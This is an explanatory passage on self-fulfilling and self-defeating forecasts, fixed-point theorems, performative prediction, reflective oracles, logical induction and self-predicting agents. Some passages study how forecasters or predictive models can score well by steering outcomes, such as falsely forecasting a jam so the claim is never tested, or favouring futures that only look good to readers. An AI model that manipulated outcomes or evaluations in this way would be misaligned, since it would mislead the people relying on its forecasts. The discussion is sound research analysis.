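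The 1954 papers proved that such a forecast exists whenever the outcome stays within fixed limits and depends *continuously* on the forecast, meaning that it never jumps as the forecast changes. Simon's argument can be drawn in a square, with the forecast along the bottom, from 0 to 1, and the outcome up the side. On the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, the outcome equals the forecast. Any continuous response function is a curve with no gaps from the left side to the right. It starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

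Let g(p) = b(p) − p. Since b(p) is a chance, it lies between 0 and 1, so g(0) is at least 0 and g(1) is at most 0. If g is continuous, then by the intermediate value theorem it equals 0 at some p from 0 to 1, and there b(p) = p. For forecasts of several numbers, the papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the result to more dimensions.

Someone has a fixed point however strongly they resist the forecast, provided that their conduct changes smoothly with their credence. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, summed up the result as showing that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct alternative.

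According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics, including Henshel in 1995, thought that the assumption of continuity misrepresents how people react, so the theorem rarely applies. Votes, for example, come in whole numbers, but such small steps make little difference. If a thousand voters change their minds at different points, the pollster can still find a forecast that is right to within about one vote. The objection is much stronger if many people act at the same threshold, or if a government imposes restrictions once the forecast passes a certain level.

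The theorem may also fail in more realistic economies. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast might not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved cases, unless the forecaster used only a very narrow class of data.

Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may not know enough to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know how much people will believe the forecast, because the correct forecast depends on it. If the voters in the example reacted half as strongly, the correct announcement would be 58. Someone forecasting her own conduct doesn't have to guess whether the public will believe her, but she still has to know how she reacts to her own expectations.

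### Revising a forecast until it holds

One way to look for a fixed point is to adopt a credence, work out how likely the act then is, adopt that chance as the new credence, and repeat. The table shows the results for three response functions. The middle function is cut off at 0 and 1 because a chance can't fall outside that range.

| Revision | b(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p | b(p) = 1.25 − 1.5p, cut off | b(p) = 1 below ½, 0 from ½ up |
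|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.684 | 0.725 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.490 | 0.1625 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.606 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.536 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.578 | 1 | 1 |

With b(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p, the fixed point is 0.5625, since 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5625 = 0.5625. The credence swings above and below this value but gets closer each time.

With b(p) = 1.25 − 1.5p, the fixed point is 0.5. A person whose credence starts there will keep it, but one who starts at 0.6 moves further from 0.5 with each revision, until the credence hits the limits and alternates between 1 and 0 for ever.

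The last function has no fixed point, because it jumps from above the diagonal to below it without touching it. Ana's sentence about her own credence has the same response function. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, use nearly the same function to show that a computer model may have no stable setting when its predictions affect the data it learns from. They also describe a real jump in Wisconsin, where public schools gave extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff. Students just below the cutoff were much more likely to graduate than those just above it.

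A short calculation explains why the first function settles and the second doesn't. Suppose b is a straight line with slope s, so that b(p) = a + sp, and call its fixed point p\*. Then p\* = a + sp\*, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

b(p) − p\* = s(p − p\*).

Each revision multiplies the error by s, so after n revisions the error is sⁿ times its starting value. It shrinks towards zero if s is between −1 and 1. If s is negative, the credence alternates between too high and too low.

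In the first column of the table, the starting error of 0.3375 shrinks by a factor of 0.6 at each step, and falls below 0.01 after seven revisions. The woman's original response function, 0.9 − 0.8p, has a slope of −0.8. Starting from 0.9, she needs 17 revisions to get within 0.01 of 0.5, but she gets that close eventually from any starting point. In the second column the slope is −1.5, so the error grows by half at each step until it reaches the limits.

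The rule also works when b is a curve. If its slope stays between −s and s, for some s below 1, each revision shrinks the error to at most s times its previous size. Economists have a similar rule for markets in which prices depend on what people expect. Desgranges and Gauthier (2013) cite Roger Guesnerie's 1992 result that, in the linear models they study, an equilibrium of expectations is stable only if the outcome's sensitivity to beliefs is less than one. The result assumes that everyone knows this sensitivity, and knows that everyone knows it.

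A steep slope doesn't always prevent a person from settling, because she can revise more cautiously. Suppose she moves only a quarter of the way from her current credence to the chance it produces, like the man in Damascus when he deliberates gradually. With a slope of s, each revision then multiplies the error by 1 − ¼(1 − s). If s = −1.5, this multiplier is 0.375, so a credence of 0.6 moves to 0.5375, then to about 0.514, and on towards 0.5. But caution doesn't help if the slope is greater than 1, because the multiplier is then also greater than 1, however small the steps.

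### More than one correct forecast

A continuous response function that never slopes upwards has exactly one fixed point, because the diagonal rises and the curve can't meet it twice. The function has this shape when people react against their forecasts or ignore them. When people go along with a forecast, there may be several fixed points.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Readers use this forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In the example, the chance of a run when the newspaper publishes p is

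b(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so the newspaper would be right if it published any of those numbers. The slopes at these points are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64. If the newspaper keeps revising its forecast, the forecast therefore moves towards 0.1 from any starting point below 0.6, and towards 0.9 from any starting point above 0.6. It stays at 0.6 only if it starts exactly there. Two newspapers with equally good information could settle on 0.1 and 0.9, and both would be correct.

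Palacio-Vera models groups with two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy, and "trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. When nearly everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even if no correct private one was possible, because the announcement settles an outcome that was otherwise open. The man who takes "I always give in" as a verdict on his character likewise does what he expects himself to do, and before he settles on a forecast there may be nothing definite for him to discover.

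### Finding a correct forecast

If someone knows her response function and it is continuous, she can find a fixed point without revising her credence. She starts with the range from 0 to 1 and tests the midpoint. If b(½) is greater than ½, there is a fixed point in the upper half, and if it is smaller, there is one in the lower half. She then tests the midpoint of that half and continues in the same way. Ten tests narrow the range to a width of less than a thousandth. This method works for both 1.25 − 1.5p and 0.9 − 0.6p.

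A correct forecast can be much harder to find when it consists of many numbers that affect one another. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) studies models that influence their own data, using a measure of response strength that plays the part of the slope. When this measure is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a stable model. But when it is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem for which nobody expects a fast method (technically, the problem is PPAD-complete). This is a worst-case result, and some large problems may still be easy, but it means that a proof that a correct forecast exists can be of little help in finding it.

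Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that the 1954 papers left this problem open, and offers a way around it that also works for jumps. The forecaster may choose among forecasts at random. In the jump example, suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each time to choose between 0.49 and 0.51. The act always happens when the forecast is 0.49 and never when it is 0.51, so it happens half the time, which matches the average forecast.

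Farina and Perdomo prove that a stable mixture of this kind can always be found, without assuming anything about how people respond. They use learning methods that, over time, do about as well as the best single forecast would have done on the same data. A random choice among the forecasts such a method has made is approximately stable, and gets closer to stable the longer the method runs.

The mixture is right on average, although each forecast in it is off by about a half. That average accuracy is useful to a school that forecasts the results of thousands of students, but it doesn't help a person who knows what she currently believes, because she can work out from her own credence that the credence is wrong, as Ana can with her sentence X.

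### When a good score rewards a bad forecast

People who want honest forecasts often use a *scoring rule*, which grades a forecast after the event. A rule is *proper* if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. The Brier score, which is based on squared error, is proper. But the guarantee that honest reports have the best expected score assumes that the forecast does not affect the event.

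Suppose Ana is going to take a driving test, and being confident helps her, so that b(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. Her fixed point is 0.6. If her forecast is p and her true chance of passing is q, her expected squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses this division to explain what goes wrong. The term (p − q)² measures how far the forecast is from the true chance. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest when q is a half. If the forecast can't affect q, Ana can improve her score only by moving p closer to q, but if it can, she can also improve her score by making the event more predictable.

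With the honest forecast of 0.6, the inaccuracy is zero and the expected error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If she forecasts 1, her chance of passing rises to 0.8. Her forecast is then 0.2 too high, which adds 0.04 to the expected error, but the unpredictability falls to 0.16, so the total is 0.20. For this response function, the expected error of a forecast p is 0.3 − 0.1p, so raising her forecast always improves her expected score.

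Ana may not mind, since she is also more likely to pass. But the same score could reward her for a forecast that makes her more likely to fail. If b(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the honest forecast is 0.4, again with an expected error of 0.24. By forecasting 0, she lowers her chance of passing to 0.2 and her expected error to 0.20. Caie's test for Ana's credence in X has the same feature, because it scores each credence in the world that would result from it.

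Oesterheld and colleagues proved that replacing the Brier score with another proper rule does not solve the problem in general. For every strictly proper rule (one that gives the best expected score only to honest reports), there are response functions with a single fixed point and slopes below 1 for which some dishonest report scores better than the honest one. They also showed that, for a smooth response function drawn at random from a suitably varied distribution, the best report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0. With the Brier score and two outcomes, for instance, a small move away from the fixed point improves the score unless the fixed point is exactly ½ or the slope there is zero.

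The dishonesty may be slight if the forecast has little influence. With b(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p, the honest report is still 0.6, but the best report is 0.65, which makes the true chance 0.6125. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random linear response functions with five outcomes each and found that the best report was off by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets of probabilities.

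For events with two outcomes, a rule can keep the error as small as one likes, given a limit on how steep the response can be. But the stakes then have to vary enormously. In one illustration, a human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near a half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

Another approach is to change what the forecaster tries to do. In *repeated* revision, as in the table, the forecaster gives the best forecast of the current chance at each step and ignores how changing the forecast will affect that chance. If Ana starts at 1 with b(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, her chance is 0.8, so she revises her forecast to 0.8. Her chance is then 0.7, and after the next revision 0.65, so her forecasts approach the honest forecast of 0.6. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* applies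 the same idea to training forecasting models. The training method treats the outcome as fixed while it adjusts the forecast, so it does not reward the model for steering events.

Boeken and colleagues propose subtracting an estimate of the unpredictability from the score, which leaves only the inaccuracy. Ana would then score 0 for the honest forecast and 0.04 for forecasting 1. But the estimate requires several outcomes that follow from the same forecast, and a person often makes a particular choice only once.

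They also recommend *conditional* forecasts. Suppose officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. No single forecast can be right, but "there will be an outbreak without distancing and none with it" stays true whatever the officials do. The teacher's warning to the student about failing was a conditional forecast. The woman can make one too, by forecasting what she will do if she rehearses a refusal and what she will do if she doesn't.

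Conditional forecasts can be correct, but the usual scores may not reward correct ones, because only one of the conditions will occur. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict. The forecaster can falsely predict a terrible jam there, which sends all the drivers to Route B, where traffic is easier to predict accurately. The false forecast is never tested because no one takes Route A.

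A stable forecast can score badly. In one of Perdomo's examples, the chance of an event is always 0.01 nearer to ½ than the forecast, except that a forecast of exactly ½ makes the chance 0.51. No single forecast is correct, but a random mixture of ½ and a number just above it is right on average. This mixture is about the least accurate forecast available, with an expected squared error of about 0.25. Always forecasting 0 would make the chance of the event 0.01 and reduce the expected squared error to 0.01.

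### Choosing among correct forecasts

If several forecasts would each be correct if believed, a person might as well adopt the one with the best results. Demski's *FixDT*, short for "fixed-point decision theory", sets out a decision theory based on this idea. Demski credits much of the thinking to others, chiefly Scott Garrabrant, who named the theory.

Most theories assume that an agent begins with a probability for each statement. In FixDT, the agent begins with a map. Given any set of probabilities that the agent might adopt, the map returns the probabilities that would then be accurate. A response function is a map of this kind for a single act. An agent that thinks its beliefs have no influence on the world has a map that always returns the same answer. The agent then follows two rules:

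- The *epistemic constraint* is that it may adopt only probabilities that the map returns unchanged.
- The *instrumental constraint* is that, among these, it must adopt the ones with the highest expected utility.

Demski's example comes from the Harry Potter books, in which people reach a magical railway platform by walking through a wall, but only if they believe they can. "I will get through" and "I won't get through" are both fixed points, so someone who wants to catch the train should believe the first. This differs from ordinary wishful thinking because the epistemic constraint rules out beliefs that would turn out false.

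FixDT requires the map to be continuous, which guarantees a fixed point. An agent that faces a jump from 1 to 0 has to represent it as a very steep slope, and will settle on a credence close to ½. Demski regards this as a limit on the agent's knowledge of itself. The agent can meet its own standard, but its forecast is wrong because the real chance is 0 or 1.

FixDT also doesn't need a separate list of actions. Suppose a robot's motor turns on when the robot is confident that it will, and stays off otherwise. The robot can then start the motor by adopting the belief that it will start. The robot's actions are the parts of the world that respond to its beliefs in this way, much as Velleman treats an intention as a belief that makes itself true.

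For this to work, the robot has to learn which parts of the world respond to it. Demski doubts that it can always do so, because it sees only what happens, not what the chances would have been if it had believed something else. Suppose, for example, that a man has credence p that he will hold out against his relatives, and that his actual chance of holding out always equals his credence, so b(p) = p. He gives equal weight to this correct map and to a gloomier one, on which his chance is only half his credence. His overall map is the average of p and p/2, which is 0.75p, and its only fixed point is 0. So he expects to give in, and he does. Both maps give him no chance of holding out when p = 0, so the experience gives him no reason to doubt the gloomier one, and he never learns that he would have held out if he had been sure he would.

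Demski thinks fixed points are easier to learn if they attract nearby forecasts. Suppose the newspaper's forecast of a bank run is 0.62, just above the fixed point at 0.6. The real chance is then about 0.624. Over many such forecasts, runs will be slightly more common than the newspaper predicted, so learning from them will move its forecast further from 0.6. Near 0.9, learning moves the forecast towards the fixed point there instead.

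Demski stresses that this argument is informal and does not prove that FixDT must fail. It also seems to apply to slopes above 1 but not below −1, even though fixed points of both kinds repel under full revision. With b(p) = 1.25 − 1.5p, for example, someone who forecasts 0.52 will find that the act happens only 47 per cent of the time. That is evidence for lowering the forecast towards the fixed point at 0.5, and a learner who makes small corrections will reach it.

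A reviewer of Demski's post sketched how an agent that chooses only among attracting fixed points could learn which of two switches it controls and which is a fair coin. The reviewer saw nothing wrong with leaving out the other fixed points. But whether a fixed point is attracting doesn't depend on whether it is good. The newspaper could learn to forecast a 0.9 chance of a bank run and be right, although everyone would be better off with 0.1.

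*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a similar danger with computer models that forecast share prices. The model predicts a fall, its users sell, and prices fall. Refusing to act on forecasts that lead somewhere bad is an unreliable safeguard, because it favours futures that *look* good to people who read the forecast, and people are poor judges of complicated events far ahead. Even when a forecast plainly looks bad, each investor may still do best by selling.

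Demski considers biasing forecasts towards better outcomes, an idea from a theory of the mind called active inference. In the example, a news network forecasts how many banks will suffer runs each week, and the real number is always about 5 per cent higher than the forecast. If the reporters honestly correct their forecast each week, 20 runs become 21, then 22, and the number doubles in about 14 weeks. The executives therefore tell them to forecast 10 per cent fewer runs than they expect. The forecasts are then no longer honest, and the policy can fail if viewers notice it and add the missing 10 per cent back on before deciding whether to withdraw their money.

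## Formal reasoners that include themselves in their models

An agent that uses FixDT starts with a map of how its beliefs affect the world. Most reasoners have to work this out or learn it. Any program that gives definite yes-or-no predictions will also fail on some machine that does the opposite of what the program predicts. Researchers have still designed several idealised reasoners that predict themselves well, mostly by giving up either definite answers or perfectly precise self-knowledge.

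### Oracles that answer borderline questions at random

In computability theory, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it may be unable to work out itself. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe an oracle for questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. These programs may also toss coins, so each has some probability of outputting 1. A query consists of a program M and a threshold p, and means "Is the probability that M outputs 1 greater than p?" If M is certain to stop and output either 0 or 1, a *reflective* oracle must answer as follows:

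- If the probability is greater than p, the answer is yes.
- If the probability is less than p, the answer is no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

A contrary program M contains its own code and queries the oracle about whether M's probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½. M outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

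If 1 − x is greater than ½, the oracle must always answer yes, so x is 1 and 1 − x is 0, which is a contradiction. If 1 − x is less than ½, the oracle must always answer no, so x is 0 and 1 − x is 1, which is also a contradiction. So 1 − x must be exactly ½. Then x is also ½, which the third rule allows. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer yes to this query with probability ½. If M uses a threshold of 0.8 instead, the same reasoning shows that M outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and the oracle answers yes with probability 0.2.

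M still does the opposite of every answer it gets, but when the oracle's answer is a fair coin flip, M's output is also equally likely to be 0 or 1. The oracle escapes the diagonal construction because it is right about M's *probability* of outputting 1 and does not predict M's output on a particular run. That is a real loss, since the predictor in the photon experiment had to name the actual result.

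A program can estimate its own probability of outputting 1 to any precision by querying the oracle repeatedly, halving the range of possible values each time. But it can't always determine the exact value, because the oracle may answer at random when the threshold equals that value.

### Where the fixed point comes from

The contrary program's response function jumps from 1 to 0 at ½, so its graph misses the diagonal. The third rule allows every value from 0 to 1 at exactly ½. This adds a vertical segment to the graph, which crosses the diagonal at ½.

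Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends Brouwer's to cases like this, in which one point may have a range of permitted values. Fallenstein and colleagues apply it to every program and threshold at once. They take a list of the odds of each answer and each program's probability of outputting 1, then adjust it, using the oracle's rules to correct the odds and the programs' code to correct the probabilities. A list that needs no adjustment describes a reflective oracle. Because the list is infinitely long, they need an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem, which guarantees that a list that needs no adjustment exists but gives no method for finding one.

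Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. A reflective oracle must answer questions about it as if the probability of a 1 were some particular number between 0.3 and 0.5. The oracle therefore doesn't solve the halting problem, since its answers about a program that never stops may look just like its answers about one that does.

No ordinary program can do everything that a program with a reflective oracle can. But *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier proof that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of estimates that converge to the oracle's probabilities. The program can't compute how close its estimates are, so the estimate after a million steps may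 be good or useless.

There is also more than one reflective oracle. Suppose a program outputs 1 if the oracle answers yes to "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than ½?", and 0 otherwise. An oracle can always answer yes, always answer no, or toss a fair coin, and be right in each case. The choice of oracle determines what the program does, much as the newspaper's choice of forecast determined how likely a bank run was.

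Fallenstein and colleagues designed their oracle for game theory, where the same thing happens. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, the other if they differ. If both players are programs with access to each other's code, each may try to simulate the other, and neither simulation finishes. With a shared reflective oracle, each can find a best reply without simulating anything. Their choices then form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, both choose at random with equal odds. If a game has several equilibria, each has an oracle that leads the players to it, so the theory doesn't explain how they come to agree on one.

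### Beliefs as market prices

A *logical inductor* is an ordinary program and doesn't need an oracle. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea to deal with uncertainty about mathematics. The usual laws of probability don't allow this uncertainty, because they require a reasoner to be certain of everything that logic implies. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, the reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

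Each day, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about long computations and about its own probabilities. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly publishes what it has proved. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probabilities as prices. If a statement has probability 0.7, anyone may buy or sell, for 70 cents, a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true. The program is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. (An efficient trader is one whose trades a computer can work out reasonably quickly.)

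This is close to Yudkowsky's picture of a market, in which traders remove any pattern they can profit from. Here the traders are imaginary, and the program simulates them to find out what its prices should be. The traders must change their orders gradually as prices change, so they can't switch from buying everything at 49.99 cents to selling everything at 50. This restriction makes it possible to use Brouwer's theorem to find prices that the traders can't exploit.

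The program can therefore learn about its own beliefs. Suppose that every day it prices the statement "Today's price for the day's conjecture is between 60 and 70 cents", with a new conjecture each day from a list that is easy to generate. It learns to price this statement close to a dollar when it is true and close to zero when it is false. Exceptions can occur when the conjecture's price is very near 60 or 70 cents, but the range for these exceptions shrinks towards zero over time.

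### A statement about its own price

Suppose the program must price a new statement each day, "Today's price for this statement is below 80 cents." This is a daily version of Ana's sentence X, with a threshold of 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price converges to 80 cents.

If the price were 75 cents or less on infinitely many days, the statement would be true on each of those days, and a trader who bought a share each time would gain at least 25 cents per share, making unlimited profits. If the price were 85 cents or more on infinitely many days, the statement would be false each time, and a trader who sold a share each time would keep at least 85 cents per share. A logical inductor rules out both kinds of unlimited profit, so from some day on, the price always stays between 75 and 85 cents. The same argument works for 79 and 81 cents, or any narrower range around 80.

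Eventually the price is so close to 80 cents that efficient traders can't tell whether it will be above or below. Someone who buys at about 80 cents gains about 20 cents if the statement is true and loses about 80 if it is false, so the price is fair only if about four-fifths of the statements are true. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the proportion of true statements keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0.8.

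The program escapes the contradiction because it can't predict its own price to enough decimal places. Ana could have a credence of ½ in X under Christiano and colleagues' result for the same reason. But no day's price is accurate, because the statement is either true or false. Anyone with enough computing power can find out which by calculating the price more precisely. The program has learnt to give paradoxical statements a reasonable price, but not to predict whether they are true.

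### Trusting one's later beliefs

By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory can't prove that all its own proofs are reliable. Logical inductors satisfy a weaker principle of self-trust. Roughly, a logical inductor's current probability for a statement, conditional on the inductor later giving that statement a probability above p, is at least p.

This principle can't hold exactly. Take the statement "On day 100, the price of this statement will be below 50 cents." If the program supposes that the price will be 50 cents or more, it should conclude that the statement is false and price it at zero. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore proved a version that allows only approximate suppositions. If the program supposes that its later price will be about 50 cents, its present price is about 50 cents too. The program can then trust its later beliefs in general and still recognise that they will be wrong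 about paradoxical statements like this one.

They also proved that today's price is close to the program's current estimate of the price on any later day. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain why this alone would not amount to trust. A reasoner could give a statement a probability of 0.5 while being sure that tomorrow it will learn the truth and then believe the opposite. Tomorrow's probability will be 0 if the statement is true and 1 if it is false, so the reasoner expects it to average 0.5, the same as today's, but does not trust tomorrow's belief at all. The self-trust principle rules this out.

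Logical inductors can also gain confidence in the axioms they use. Given any computable rule that sets a maximum proof length for each day, an inductor that reasons in Peano arithmetic will become almost certain that no proof within the day's limit leads to a contradiction. The probability it assigns to Peano arithmetic being consistent with no limit on proof length never reaches 1. The inductor can still gain more confidence than the dam program could, because it can learn from experience as well as from proof.

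All these guarantees hold only in the long run, and mostly for endless series of similar statements. The program may give a poor probability to any particular statement, and its probabilities may be badly wrong for a very long time. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program that, on day 17, assigns a probability of 0.01 to one statement and 0.12 to that statement and another both being true, although the two together can't be more likely than either alone. They call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing time, and it makes no decisions, even about which problems to work on next.

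### An agent that predicts its own actions

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every environment a program could describe, gives more weight to simpler ones, and searches through all its possible plans for the best. Its own future actions are part of that search, so it doesn't have to predict them.

*Self-Predictive Universal AI*, a 2023 paper by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, introduced *Self-AIXI*, an agent that uses self-prediction instead of this search. The agent has one model of its environment and another of its own *policy*, the rule that gives its next action, or the probability of each possible action, after any history. It calculates the expected reward of each available action, assuming that it will then behave as its self-model predicts, and takes the action with the highest. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people plan in much the same way, because we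 make plans without knowing what we will do later.

Such an agent can get stuck with a false self-model. Suppose it gets $1 for staying in a room and $10 for going through two doors in a row. If its self-model predicts that it would turn back after the first door, staying looks better, so it stays. If it had gone through the first door, it would have seen that going through the second was worth $10 and done that too. But it never goes through the first door, so it never learns that its self-model is wrong. The man with the gloomier view of his own resolve made a similar mistake, and his experience couldn't correct it either.

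Catt and colleagues offered a proof that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the proof relies on two assumptions that nobody had shown to hold. The first is that the agent's self-model includes its actual policy among the possibilities. The second is a technical condition on what the agent expects of itself after actions it doesn't take, and the agent in the room goes wrong in these expectations.

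Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, avoid the second assumption by having the agent occasionally act at random. The agent in the room would then sometimes go through the first door, and could find out what it does next. Kim and Lee prove that in the long run, such an agent gets within any chosen margin of the best possible reward. Random actions can lower the reward, however, so a smaller margin requires the agent to take fewer of them. Kim and Lee also describe an agent that predicts only its own future reward, without a separate model of its environment or its policy. Both proofs still need a version of the first assumption.

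### A grain of truth

That assumption is an example of what Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called a *grain of truth* in their 1993 work on games. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they assign a probability above zero to what the other players actually do. For an agent that predicts itself, this means its hypotheses must include its own policy.

An agent can learn to forecast about as well as the true hypothesis even if it initially gives that hypothesis a small probability. Suppose this probability is one in a thousand. The agent's overall forecast then always gives the observed events at least a thousandth of the probability that the true hypothesis gives them. If the agent kept making substantially worse forecasts than the true hypothesis, the ratio of these two probabilities would eventually fall below a thousandth, so its forecasts must improve.

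A grain of truth is hard to guarantee because the agent's policy depends on its forecasts, which depend on its list of hypotheses. Suppose the list contains every policy that an ordinary program can follow. No ordinary program can learn to predict all of these, because the list would also include a program that runs the predictor and does the opposite of what it predicts. A predictor that can learn everything on the list must therefore be more powerful than an ordinary program, and an agent that relies on it may follow a policy that isn't on the list. Adding more powerful policies to the list requires a still more powerful predictor. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that giving the programs an oracle that never answers at random doesn't solve this problem, however powerful the oracle is.

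Short lists of strategies can avoid the problem. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Within a round, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then always defect. The best reply is a strategy of the same kind, so it is already on the list. But this works for one known game and a narrow range of opponents.

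Wyeth and colleagues give a general solution that uses a reflective oracle. Their list contains every policy that a program with access to the oracle can follow. Some of these programs may never halt, but the oracle fills in the missing probabilities, so every policy is complete. A program with the oracle can also implement a predictor that can learn all these policies. It can implement an agent that uses its forecasts to choose the best action too, because the oracle can compare two actions and may choose at random when they are equally good. Self-AIXI's policy is therefore on its own list. With a suitable oracle, all of this is limit-computable.

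Earlier results had suggested that no rich class of strategies could work. Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that tiny random changes to the payoffs of a game like matching pennies almost always make one of a player's two options better than the other. Rational players then won't choose at random, so either they can't predict each other or one of them could exploit the other's predictable choice. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their programs can't represent changes by arbitrary real numbers, and that the way the oracle fills in missing probabilities can make two options exactly equal. The reply is correct within their model, but it shows that much of the players' agreement comes from the oracle.

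They also acknowledge that it is hard to justify assuming that separate people share an oracle. The assumption is easier to justify for a single mind, because the same agent makes the predictions and takes the predicted actions, and can use one oracle for both.

### How well a predictor can do against itself

Kusum studies what such a predictor can learn from a sequence of 0s and 1s. The starting point is *Solomonoff induction*, a theoretical prediction method that combines all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. With a reflective oracle, the predictor becomes one of its own hypotheses, and other hypotheses can use its forecasts.

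The difference shows in a sequence where every second digit repeats the one before it and the others may be anything. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that the original form of Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this rule if someone uses its own forecasts to choose the unrestricted digits, but that a corrected form, whose probabilities add up to 1, does learn it. Kusum later proved that, however the unrestricted digits are chosen, the predictor with a reflective oracle learns every computable rule of this kind, including rules that give only the probability of a digit.

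Kusum's theorem also limits the total error. Suppose a rule gives the chance of a 1 at certain positions, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for the rule. The expected sum of the squared errors at those positions, over the whole infinite sequence, is at most

½(K + C) ln 2,

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. If K + C were 1,000, for example, the sum would be at most about 347, and the expected number of forecasts off by more than 0.1 would be at most about 34,700. The theorem doesn't specify when those errors will occur.

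Another of Kusum's results holds for every sequence, even one designed to defeat the predictor. If the predictor makes infinitely many forecasts in some range, such as between 0.3 and 0.4, then in the long run the proportion of 1s that follow them matches the average forecast. (More exactly, forecasts near the ends of the range count for less.) Suppose an opponent makes the next digit 1 whenever the forecast is below ½, and 0 otherwise. If infinitely many forecasts were below 0.4, a 1 would follow each of them, so the proportion of 1s would exceed the average forecast. For the same reason, there can't be infinitely many forecasts above 0.6, and the argument works for any narrower range around ½. So the forecasts tend to ½, and about half the digits are 1s. The predictor is then right on average but at least ½ away from the truth each time, just as Ana is with X.

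### Predicting oneself and the world together

Self-AIXI uses separate models for itself and its environment, so it learns nothing about other agents from finding out its own next action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model for both. Each of its agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent and how it learns. The agent predicts its own actions together with its *percepts*, the observations and rewards it receives.

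This matters when the world contains similar agents. Suppose two copies of a program play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that has a credence c that the other will make the same choice as itself expects

3c dollars from cooperating, and c + 5(1 − c) = 5 − 4c dollars from defecting.

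Cooperating is better if c is more than 5/7, or about 0.71. At a credence of 0.9, the agent expects $2.70 from cooperating and $1.40 from defecting. Meulemans and colleagues also show why an agent might start with a high credence. A universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs, so an agent that favours simple hypotheses gives the first more weight.

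This is evidential decision theory. Causal decision theorists object that defecting gives a better outcome whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues answer that an agent that is part of the world should account for real similarities between itself and others. The two sides disagree about how to choose, but a causal decision theorist could accept the same predictions.

If the agent's hypotheses include the true universe, its forecasts of its own actions and percepts come to match the true chances. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a class of hypotheses that meets this condition and includes every computable universe. Their agent can then predict others that are predicting it, without an endless series of simulations. But its forecasts are guaranteed to become accurate only along the history that occurs, so, like the agent in the room, it may have false beliefs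 about what would follow an action it never takes.

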